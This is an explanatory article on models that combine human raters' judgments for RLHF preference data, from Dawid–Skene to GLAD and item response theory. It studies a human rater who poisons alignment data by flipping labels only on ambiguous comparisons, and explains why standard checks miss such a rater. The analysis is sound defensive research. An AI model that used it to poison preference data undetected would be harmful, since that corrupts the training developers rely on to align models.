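# Item difficulty models and attacks confined to ambiguous comparisons

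## How judgments from many raters are combined

Much of the data researchers use to train and test AI systems consists of human judgments, such as whether a comment is abusive, what a photograph shows, or which of two answers a person prefers. The people who make these judgments are called raters, and each thing they judge is called an item. Raters make mistakes and disagree with one another, so data collectors who want reliable labels often ask several raters to judge the same item and then combine their answers.

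Statisticians have built models for combining judgments from many raters since the 1970s. Some estimate how reliable each rater is. Others also estimate how hard each item is, and attribute disagreement on hard items more to the items than to the raters. That is fair to honest raters, but it might also protect a dishonest rater who cheats only where honest raters already disagree. This matters in practice because developers use human comparisons to shape the behaviour of language models, and many of those comparisons are close calls.

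### Collecting preferences

Developers gather these comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a prompt and two responses, usually written by language models, and picks the better one. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) represent each judgment as a prompt, two responses and a label that is 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The developer uses thousands of these records to train a reward model, which scores responses, until preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones. The usual rule linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model.

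Rating interfaces vary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one, though developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters had to choose between two research reports and give their main reason in one to three sentences. The collectors kept these reasons for audits and did not train on them.

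Usually only one rater sees each comparison. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd raters and two experts. For their training labels they kept one of the four votes at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets with overlapping raters and found that in PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, no two people had judged the same item. Projects that do collect overlapping votes get only a handful per comparison. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, required three to five raters per comparison and needed more than 6,400 raters to build a dataset of some 40,000 comparisons. Extra votes are easier to get when language models do the rating. In *TaP* (2025), at least five models judged each pair.

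These figures are for public data. The largest collections belong to companies that hire professional raters through vendors and disclose little about the process, so the overlap in those collections could be higher or lower.

The available methods depend on how much overlap there is between the comparisons that raters judge. With one vote per comparison, a statistical model has no disagreement on an item to explain, and the collector can compare raters with each other only by giving some items to several people. Rater identities also matter, but the public release of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, doesn't include them. To estimate the reliability of its raters in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) had to use the position of each vote in the record as a substitute for the rater's identity.

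### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine several votes on an item is to accept the answer that most raters gave. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* that this rule assumes votes are independent and equally good. It works well when most raters are reliable and each item has many votes, but items in preference data seldom have many.

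Equal weighting can greatly reduce accuracy when votes are few. Suppose three raters, Ruth, Sam and Tove, judge comparisons that have a right answer, and are correct 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, each erring independently. Their majority vote is correct about 83% of the time, so the collector would do better to use Ruth's votes alone.

An even number of votes can tie, and ties are common in preference data. Jha found that the two experts on a MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the tie rule decided the "expert majority" on about half the dataset. Depending on that rule, the expert and crowd majorities had opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. Majority vote also discards the margin. Huang and colleagues note that a developer who trains only on the winning answer treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote.

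### Guessing the truth and scoring the raters

Preferring Ruth is difficult because nobody knows in advance that she is the good rater. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way around this problem. It was the first well-known latent-truth model, which treats the right label of each item as unknown and infers it together with the raters' reliability. They described each rater by a table of probabilities, such as how often the rater says A, and how often B, when the right answer is A. With two possible answers, the table reduces to two numbers, or to a single accuracy if the rater errs equally often in both directions.

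Expectation-maximization (EM) can estimate both the right answers and the raters' accuracies when the collector knows neither. It alternates between two simple calculations, working out the most probable answers from the estimated accuracies and scoring the raters against those answers.

In one example, Ruth, Sam and Tove all judge the same 100 comparisons. They agree on 39. Ruth disagrees with the other two on 15, Sam on 19 and Tove on 27. The first guess at the truth is the majority answer for each comparison, which Ruth matches 85% of the time, Sam 81% and Tove 73%. The next step weights each person's votes by those scores and recomputes the answers as probabilities. Scoring the raters against these probabilities gives about 83%, 77% and 66%, and the weighting and scoring steps then repeat.

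After many rounds, the scores for Ruth, Sam and Tove settle at 90%, 70% and 60%, the accuracies that produced these counts. No one supplied a right answer, so the information comes from how often the raters agree. Ruth matches Sam on 66 comparisons and Tove on 58, while Sam and Tove match on only 54. If errors are independent, the person who agrees most with everyone else is probably right most often.

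In 15 of the comparisons, Ruth chose A and the other two raters chose B. If A is right, the probability of those three votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. With no prior reason to favour either answer, the probability that A is right is 0.108 / 0.150, or 0.72, which is the item's soft label. The hard label is the more probable answer, here A, even though the majority chose B. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses the share of raters who preferred a response as its soft label, which would give A one third regardless of who cast the votes. An attacker can shift a soft label slightly by changing any one vote, but can change a hard label only by moving the probability across one half.

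Each round of EM fits the votes at least as well as the one before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is only locally the best. There is also always a mirror-image solution that fits equally well. If every right answer is swapped for the wrong one, and Ruth, Sam and Tove are given accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40%, the same votes are exactly as probable. Starting from the majority answer selects the version in which most raters are mostly right. A dishonest majority could therefore reverse the whole solution, but a few dishonest raters among many cannot do so this way. Labels from a trusted source can also be used to choose between the two versions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used the method to combine the answers of two language models, started from human gold labels.

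Two assumptions of the Dawid–Skene method are more doubtful when the items are preferences. The first is that a rater's error rates are the same on every item, easy or hard, and models with item difficulty change this. The second is that a right answer exists. Liu and colleagues argue that a preference comparison typically has no true label, since people may legitimately want different things. Jha's data support this. On the 2,885 MultiPref items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters also agreed with each other, the experts and the crowd raters picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Huang and colleagues, who apply the Dawid–Skene method to preferences, accept that there may be no true label and treat the inferred answer as a summary of the votes.

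### The dishonest rater

Most quality control is designed to catch careless raters. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a rater attends to some fraction of the items and answers the rest at random. A malicious rater, as Jin and colleagues define one, instead tends to give an answer other than the one they believe correct. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also distinguishes random noise from deliberate flips, and most of the defences it surveys address one or the other.

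In this threat model, a few raters in a large pool are malicious or have had their accounts taken over. They control only their own votes and cannot write prompts or responses, alter other people's votes or interfere with training. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, regard an attacker who can change only labels as arguably the most realistic kind. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, likewise study a fixed set of comparisons in which only the labels can change. Both papers let the attacker choose which labels to flip from across the dataset. A hired rater can label only the items assigned to them, so those results describe a stronger attacker than the one considered here.

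An attacking rater wants to change what the reward model learns and to stay in the pool, but these goals conflict. Removal affects past work as well as future work, because crowdsourcing platforms that remove a poor performer typically delete all of that person's answers and have other raters redo the items, according to Jin and colleagues. If the collector catches the rater at any point before training, the attack fails.

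*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers did not filter raters by agreement in their 2022 work on RLHF, though they banned a small number whose data were very poor.

### What "detected" can mean

A collector can detect a bad rater in three ways, and a rater caught in one may pass the other two.

One possible sign of a malicious rater is a low estimated reliability. The collector fits a latent-truth model and examines the raters with the lowest scores. Huang and colleagues did this for MultiPref's 227 raters, scoring each by the average probability of giving the right answer. The mean was 0.646 and most scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8, with a tail below 0.4. The tail was mainly raters who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely, but by itself it is weak evidence of bad intent.

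Collectors can also check raters with gold items, whose right answers they already know. Platforms use these items in an entry quiz and then hide more of them among the ordinary work. A rater's gold score does not depend on other raters' answers, so a group of dishonest raters cannot raise their scores by agreeing with each other. But in preference data, the items with known answers are mostly the easy ones.

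Collectors therefore also have an expert re-judge a sample of each rater's work, which Liu and colleagues call the industry's default. They calculated how many answers the expert would have to check to tell a fully attentive rater from one who guesses on a tenth or a fifth of the items. On three of four preference datasets, the expert had to check 100 to 500 answers per rater to keep the risks of passing the guesser and failing the attentive rater reasonably low, because most comparisons were close to toss-ups. Far fewer were enough on the fourth dataset, where the better response was usually clear. These figures are optimistic because they come from a lower bound on the error of any possible test. They also apply only to raters who guess at random, not to those who choose which items to lie about.

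The last is an outlying response pattern. The collector checks whether a rater's behavior resembles other people's, not whether the votes are right. The checks cover how often the rater picks the response on the left, how long each answer takes, and whether the votes follow the length of the responses or coincide with another account's. A rater can be unusual in these ways and still be accurate.

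Some collectors routinely filter out odd votes, which is different from flagging a rater. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues took votes on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. This can delete a lone dishonest vote without identifying the rater, so removing the rater takes a separate decision.

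## Models that estimate difficulty as well as ability

Suppose Ruth picks the wrong response when one of the two is plainly false, and Sam picks the wrong one when the two are almost the same. The Dawid–Skene method ignores difficulty, so it counts these mistakes equally, but Ruth's is much stronger evidence of carelessness or dishonesty.

*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) introduced GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), a latent-truth model that estimates the right labels, the difficulty of the items and the ability of the raters together, without any known answers. Whitehill and colleagues knew of no earlier model that could do this efficiently. They designed GLAD for sorting images into two categories, but it applies equally well to choosing between two responses.

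### Ability multiplied by ease

GLAD describes each rater by a number α, the rater's ability, which can be positive or negative. It describes each item by a positive number β, the inverse difficulty, which is larger for easier items. The probability that a rater gives the right answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)).

The product αβ is the log-odds of a correct vote, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chances of being right and wrong. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50% accuracy, and log-odds of 2.2 to 90%.

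As β approaches zero, so does the product, and even the best rater is right only half the time. As β grows, any rater with positive ability becomes almost certain to answer correctly. A rater with α = 0 guesses on every item, however easy, and a rater with a very large α is nearly always right. Raters with negative α are wrong more often than right. Whitehill and colleagues call them adversarial, though they note that someone who misunderstood the instructions would look the same. Such raters can tell the two answers apart, so the collector can still learn from their votes by reversing them.

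The table shows the probability of a correct vote for four raters on three items.

| Rater | Easy item (β = 2) | Hard item (β = 0.5) | Near toss-up (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able (α = 2) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Weak (α = 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Guessing (α = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inverting (α = −2) | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The able rater and the inverting rater are 96 percentage points apart on the easy item but only 10 points apart on the near toss-up, so a single vote on the near toss-up is very weak evidence of which rater cast it.

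### Fitting the model

EM fits GLAD by alternating two steps, as it does for the Dawid–Skene model. The expectation step, or E step, works out how probable each answer is under the current values of α and β. Every vote for A adds that rater's αβ to the log-odds that A is right, and every vote for B subtracts it. If both answers start out equally likely, this gives

log-odds that A is right = β × (total ability of those who chose A − total ability of those who chose B).

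On an item with β = 1, accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% correspond to abilities of 2.20 for Ruth, 0.85 for Sam and 0.41 for Tove. If Ruth chooses A and the other two choose B, her ability exceeds the sum of theirs by 0.94, and the probability that A is right is 0.72, as it was under Dawid–Skene. With the same votes, the probability is 0.87 on an easier item with β = 2 and 0.52 on a near toss-up with β = 0.1.

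A is the more probable answer in all three cases. Once the abilities are fixed, an item's difficulty can change its soft label but not its hard label, so difficulty affects hard labels only by changing the estimates of ability. The relative weight of two raters is also the same on every item. Ruth's vote counts 2.6 times as much as Sam's whether the item is easy or close to a toss-up. A rater who earns a high α on easy items therefore has the same advantage over other raters on disputed ones.

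The maximization step, or M step, holds the answer probabilities fixed and adjusts every α and β to make the votes as probable as possible. No formula gives the best values directly, so the software approaches them in small steps. A rater's α rises if they matched the probable answers more often than the model predicted, and an item's β falls if able raters split on it. How much a wrong vote lowers α depends on the item's β. Whitehill and colleagues found that the whole procedure took about ten minutes on one processor core for a database of a million images.

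### What the priors assume

The votes alone cannot determine α and β separately, because the predictions depend only on their product. Doubling every α and halving every β leaves the predictions unchanged. GLAD also has the same mirror-image problem as the Dawid–Skene model, except that in GLAD the mirror image reverses the sign of every α.

Prior distributions, which describe what values are plausible before anyone votes, help with both problems. Whitehill and colleagues used a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 for both α and the logarithm of β. Using the logarithm keeps β positive. Under these priors, about 16% of raters have negative ability. The median β is about 2.7, and a rater with α = 1 is right 94% of the time on an item with that β. Only about 5% of items have a β below 0.5, and about one in 2,000 has a β below 0.1.

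These priors may suit photographs, but they fit preference data poorly because many comparisons are close to toss-ups. They also affect the estimates more when there are few votes. If four raters, all with α fixed at 1, split two against two, the estimate of β is about 1.0, which implies that each rater would be right 73 or 74% of the time. With twenty such raters split ten against ten, the estimate falls only to about 0.57, for an accuracy of 64%. With the handful of votes that preference collectors usually get, GLAD with these priors would treat a tied comparison as one that most raters should get right. A collector can avoid this by choosing a prior that allows more hard items.

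Priors can also include outside knowledge. A collector who trusts the raters can make negative abilities very improbable, and one who has gold items can fix their answers in advance, which improves the other estimates.

### Models from educational testing

Psychologists had modelled ability and difficulty for decades before GLAD, in a field called item response theory. They wanted to measure students with tests whose right answers they already knew. Whitehill and colleagues describe GLAD as a version of these models for the case where the right answers are unknown. Researchers have recently begun applying item response theory to language models that judge other models' answers, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes.

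The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. The log-odds of a correct answer are the person's ability θ minus the item's difficulty b. The two-parameter model multiplies this difference by the item's discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates more able people from less able ones. The three-parameter model adds c, the chance of getting the item right by guessing. In the table below, σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which converts log-odds into a probability.

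| Model | Probability of a correct answer | Limit as difficulty grows |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (Rasch) | σ(θ − b) | 0 |
| Two-parameter | σ(a(θ − b)) | 0 |
| Three-parameter | c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)) | c |
| GLAD | σ(αβ) | 1/2, if α is finite |

The last column matters most when a rater cheats on hard items. In the Rasch model, a person with θ = 2 has a 73% chance of being right at b = 1, 50% at b = 2 and 12% at b = 4. A chance as low as 12% makes sense for an open-ended exam question, since a student who cannot solve it will almost never write down the right answer. When there are only two possible answers, 12% accuracy means that the item misleads people, such as a photograph of a fake smile that nearly everyone takes for a real one. GLAD cannot represent such an item, because it gives any rater with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right.

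With a guessing parameter of one half, the three-parameter model behaves like GLAD on very hard items. Yang, Bai and Liu (2019), in *Modeling Random Guessing and Task Difficulty for Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, built guessing into a Rasch-type model in which a rater either knows the answer or picks one of the K options at random, so accuracy never falls below 1/K. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that when GLAD is extended to more than two options, its accuracy on very hard items still tends to one half, however many options there are, a flaw that does not affect comparisons between two responses.

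The models also differ in how much a disputed item shows about its raters. In the Rasch model, raters split evenly when an item's difficulty is close to their abilities, which is where ability matters most. On an item with b = 2, a rater with θ = 1 is right 27% of the time and one with θ = 3 is right 73% of the time. In GLAD, raters of positive ability split evenly when β is near zero, where ability hardly matters. With β = 0.1, raters with α = 1 and α = 3 are right 52% and 57% of the time. If the collector can work out the right answer to a disputed item, a wrong vote is therefore strong evidence against a rater in the Rasch model but weak evidence in GLAD. A selective attacker is protected by the assumption that hard items reduce everyone to guessing, not by the estimation of difficulty itself.

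*Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) objects that GLAD violates Rasch's principle of invariant comparison, under which a comparison of two people should not depend on which items they answered. In the Rasch model, the gap between two raters' log-odds of answering correctly is the same on every item, while in GLAD it shrinks as items get harder. This is a drawback for measuring people, but GLAD's assumption seems more realistic for preference data, because even the most skilled rater can't reliably pick the better of two responses that are almost equally good.

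### A version that rules out adversaries

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) combined the three-parameter model with Dawid–Skene in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*. Each rater has one ability for items whose right answer is positive and another for items whose right answer is negative, and each item has its own difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameter. For categories with no natural order, such as two brands a consumer chooses between, they recommend a single ability per rater. That version suits preference comparisons, where the labels A and B are arbitrary.

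They fitted 18 variants of the model to two datasets. In one, five dentists looked for early tooth decay in roughly 4,000 X-rays. In the other, nearly 200 crowd raters judged whether one sentence implied another. They used each fitted model to simulate votes and checked whether these resembled the real ones. On the X-rays, Dawid–Skene produced too many items with divided votes, while adding difficulty brought the simulated votes close to the real ones. Adding difficulty also improved predictions of votes left out of the fitting for the X-rays, but made them slightly worse for the sentences, where no variant closely matched the number of positive votes per item.

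Han and colleagues also rule out the mirror-image solution by requiring that each rater's accuracies on positive and negative items add up to more than 100%. A rater who is right 40% of the time on both would violate this condition, so the model cannot classify anyone as adversarial. If a rater inverts most answers, the closest description the model allows is someone who guesses, so it gives their votes almost no weight, whereas GLAD would reverse the votes and use them.

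*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) imposes a similar condition on language models used as judges. Its model multiplies the strength of the judges' shared preference by each judge's responsiveness to it, and this responsiveness must be positive.

Han and colleagues warn against using their constraint when a crowd mixes honest and adversarial raters. Even if it were used, it would not exclude a selective attacker, because someone who answers most items honestly has an overall accuracy well above one half.

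### Does modelling difficulty improve the labels?

Whitehill and colleagues tested whether modelling difficulty helps by simulating 50 raters labelling 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Every rater labelled all the easy images correctly. On hard images, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54% of the time. Averaged over 20 runs, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote.

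The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but this is almost certainly reversed. Majority vote would make almost no errors with 48 good raters out of 50, whereas with two good raters and 48 bad ones it would be wrong on about a tenth of the images, which is close to the reported figure.

Dawid–Skene does worse than GLAD here because it averages each rater's accuracy over easy and hard images. Good raters are right 97.5% of the time overall and bad raters 77%, so it gives a good rater's vote about three times the weight of a bad rater's. On the hard images, where the votes conflict, the right ratio is about 18 to 1. The bad raters' perfect record on easy images gives them too much weight on hard ones. GLAD can avoid this error because it can estimate ability mainly from the images that separate good raters from bad. But the simulation suits GLAD unusually well, since each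 image had 50 votes and the hard images were hard only for bad raters.

The tests on real raters were smaller. In one, people sorted 100 computer-generated figures called Greebles into two types, and GLAD beat majority vote at every number of votes per image from two to eight. In the other, 20 raters judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were Duchenne smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes and are associated with real enjoyment. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78.12% of the photographs and majority vote did on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs. Labeling every photograph "not Duchenne" would have matched the experts on 64%.

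Later comparisons are less favourable to GLAD. In *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017), Zheng, Li and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets and found that none was consistently best. GLAD was the only one they listed as modelling difficulty. Yang, Bai and Liu used quiz questions with known difficulty levels, where GLAD should have had an advantage. It was right on 51% of the 51 hardest questions, against 47% for majority vote, a difference of two questions. Over all 1,891 questions it did slightly worse than majority vote. Their own model, which includes guessing, was right on 65% of the hardest questions.

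In *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) ran GLAD on a much larger collection of datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, however rare. On two-class datasets, GLAD averaged 0.812, about the same as majority vote at 0.809 and below Dawid–Skene at 0.844. Where items had fewer than five votes on average, GLAD scored 0.732 and majority vote 0.786, probably because a few votes are not enough to estimate a separate difficulty for every item. This result matters for preference data, which seldom have more votes per item.

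The models from educational testing give similar results. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter models to six datasets, first without the right answers and then with them. The two sets of ability estimates agreed closely on every dataset except CIFAR10N, a set of everyday images with only three votes each, the fewest of the six. Estimates of difficulty agreed less consistently, and the guessing parameter was the hardest to recover.

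This test shows that the models can rank raters without knowing the answers, but it cannot show that the ranking captures everything important about a rater. Both fits summarize overall skill in much the same way, so both could give a high score to a rater who is honest on most items and lies on a few. Wullschleger and colleagues also warn that ability estimates may be unfair to raters who hold valid minority views, a particular concern with preferences.

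Their models produced the most accurate labels on four of the six datasets, but only by small margins. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that a method finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. Two of the datasets have two classes, as preference comparisons do. On film reviews, the best of their models and GLAD both scored 0.918, Dawid–Skene 0.915 and majority vote 0.889. On pairs of sentences, the best score was 0.931, with Dawid–Skene at 0.929, GLAD at 0.926 and majority vote at 0.917. Most of the improvement over majority vote therefore comes from estimating rater reliability, and modelling difficulty adds little.

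### Which dishonest raters have researchers tested?

Whitehill and colleagues describe GLAD as highly robust to adversarial raters. They tested this by adding simulated votes to the 3,572 real votes on the smile photographs. One set of simulated raters cast up to 5,000 random votes. Another set cast up to 750 votes and tended to give the opposite of the true label on every photograph. Majority vote became much less accurate as the inverted votes increased, but GLAD stayed accurate because it estimated negative abilities for the inverting raters and reversed their votes.

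GLAD is best equipped to handle this kind of adversary, since a negative α describes this behaviour. These raters also lied about easy photographs, where a wrong answer stands out, so the result does not show that GLAD would catch a rater who lies only about difficult ones.

Wullschleger and colleagues also report a test with "adversarial annotators", but these simulated annotators voted at random. The test used Dopanim, a set of photographs of similar-looking animals labelled by 20 people, and replaced all the labels of up to half of those people. The procedure flips labels when there are two classes and draws them at random when there are more. Dopanim has 15 classes, so the replacement labels were random and were right about one time in 15. All the models coped with a few random raters, though the item response models did worse than Dawid–Skene. The item response models did better than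 Dawid–Skene when there were many random raters.

Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied deliberate attacks on several ways of combining votes, but they assumed that all items were equally hard and did not include GLAD. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) comes closest to modelling the selective attacker. It describes an adversary who answers correctly on items below a certain difficulty, but its experiments use only a simpler adversary, who avoids the right answer whenever they know it.

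## What makes a comparison ambiguous

GLAD estimates an item's β from the votes alone, without using the content of the responses. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2022) calls this "feature-blind". Any comparison on which able raters split evenly therefore gets a low β, whatever divided them. A selective attacker benefits from the low β in every case, but whether there was a right answer to lie about depends on why the raters split.

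### Four causes of an even split

Some comparisons have a right answer that few raters can check. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which sorts disagreements between raters by cause, gives an example from HelpSteer2. The prompt asks for an algorithm that finds a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers. A rater who knows some number theory would reject that response, but most others would have to go by how convincing each response sounds.

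Two responses can also be almost equally good. If a user types "hello" and both responses are friendly greetings, a rater who has to choose will pick one for no particular reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls such choices non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers people give without holding an opinion.

Weak preferences may not last. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small to be sure of the difference, though it is in the expected direction.

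A third cause is that people's values differ. When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one response might suggest turning to their faith for support and another might say that healing takes time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences between traditional and secular responses varied widely within each country. Ordinary preference data may contain fewer such comparisons than this finding suggests, because language models seldom write the traditional response unless prompted to vary their answers.

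Hiring experts does not necessarily remove this kind of disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses using a shared rubric. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the user engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. Differences in taste can be just as persistent. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot in MultiPref wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and some people prefer the longer answer.

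Finally, the instructions may not specify what to reward. Suppose a user has failed an exam. Response A gives a revision timetable, and response B offers comfort. Raters told to pick the more "helpful" response could split evenly even if they all agree that A is more practical and B is kinder. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The user's prompt can be just as vague. When a user told two chatbots to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one described itself as a robust database and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input.

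### The same votes and the same β

Suppose twenty raters, all with α = 1, split ten against ten on each of four items: the number theory question, the greetings, the condolences and the exam advice. With the priors that Whitehill and colleagues used, GLAD gives all four items a β of about 0.57 and each response a 50% chance of being right. This calculation assumes that one response is right and that the raters are trying to find it, which is clearly true only of the number theory question.

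| Cause of the split | Is there one right answer? | Would a rater repeat the vote? | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact few can check | Yes | Half the time, if guessing | Raters who know the subject |
| Nearly equal responses | Barely, or not at all | About half the time | Allowing ties |
| Divided values | No | Usually | Nothing, though a different mix of raters would change the vote |
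| Unclear instructions | Not until the collector decides | Usually | Clearer instructions |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when votes are anonymous and raters must choose A or B, no statistical method can recover the cause of ambiguity from the vote totals. The paper describes each comparison by three quantities: the average leaning μ, which runs from −1 if everyone prefers B to 1 if everyone prefers A; the persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of leanings between raters; and the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it. The votes determine only μ. An even split has μ = 0, which is compatible with pure noise, a population permanently divided in two, or raters who have no preference.

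One can measure τ by asking the same people again. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which a rater disagrees with their own earlier vote, equals τ/2. On the condolences, two raters chosen at random disagree half the time, but a rater with firm beliefs never changes their vote, so τ = 1. On the greetings, both rates are one half, so τ = 0. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference.

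Even together, the two measures would not separate all four causes. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will repeat their votes as reliably as one with strong religious beliefs, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks alone cannot detect this. It also takes someone who knows the relevant fact to tell a factually difficult comparison from a near tie.

GLAD has an advantage over the anonymous case because its data identify who cast each vote. If the raters who prefer the religious condolence also prefer traditional answers elsewhere, their votes will be correlated across items. But GLAD has only one number per rater and one per item, so it cannot represent two groups with opposite preferences on some items and the same preferences on others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) handles this better by dividing the variation in labels into parts due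 to items, raters and pairings of rater and item. Disagreement over values would appear mainly in the pairings.

### Items with a distribution of right answers

Statisticians can also drop the single right answer. Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov (2019), in *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling*, assume instead that each item has its own distribution of right answers. A might be right for 60% of people and B for 40%. For each vote, the model draws a personal right answer from this distribution, and the rater then reports it with some chance of error. Two raters can therefore disagree without either making a mistake. If A is right for a share q of people, and a rater reports their own right answer with probability a, then

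P(vote for A) = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a).

Fedorova and colleagues give the example of 210 raters, each 80% accurate, who vote 110 to 100 for A. If there is a single right answer, 100 votes on each side cancel out and the other ten favour A by odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. But then at least 100 raters made a mistake, when the expected number is 42 with a standard deviation of about 6. Under the latent distribution assumption, the observed share of 110/210 equals 0.2 + 0.6q, where q is the share of opinion favouring A. This gives a q of about 0.54, so opinion is almost evenly divided and the raters were mostly accurate.

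GLAD falls between these two results because it can lower β. With every α fixed at 1 and the usual priors, the 110–100 vote gives a β of about 0.26, so each rater has a 56% chance of being right. But the model still gives A a 93% chance of being the right answer. That number measures confidence in a single answer, so a developer who used it as a soft label would greatly overstate how many people prefer A.

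Fedorova and colleagues rebuilt three models, including GLAD, under their assumption and tested them on seven datasets. The new GLAD was more accurate than the original on three datasets, less accurate on three and equally accurate on one. Its probabilities improved more clearly. Log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, fell on five datasets, dropping from 2.07 to 0.75 on the smile photographs. However, the tests used only one reference label per item, so they show that the new probabilities are less overconfident but not that they match real divisions of opinion.

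More direct evidence shows that people accept several answers when the form allows it. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each prompt separately as acceptable or not. Three people judged each prompt, and on 85 of 107 prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of them. Even a question about a date can have two good answers, since Malaya became independent in 1957 but Malaysia was formed in 1963. The prompts covered contested local subjects, so the proportion would probably be lower in ordinary chatbot data. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that act as raters, training them to predict the whole distribution of human judgments.

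The latent distribution assumption makes a dishonest rater even harder to detect than GLAD does. When q is one half, the formula gives every rater a 50% chance of voting for A regardless of accuracy, so a vote on an evenly divided item provides no evidence about who is accurate.

### Closeness as a form of difficulty

Reward models already account for close calls, although they have no parameter called difficulty. They give each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores, Δr = r_A − r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

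P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δr)).

Raters choose A over B 90% of the time when A scores 2.2 points higher, but 55% of the time when A scores 0.2 points higher.

The basic model treats all raters alike. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, multiply the difference by a number for each rater, here called the sensitivity γ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γΔr)).

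A rater with γ = 1 follows the basic model, one with γ = 0 chooses at random, and one with γ = −1 tends to choose the worse response.

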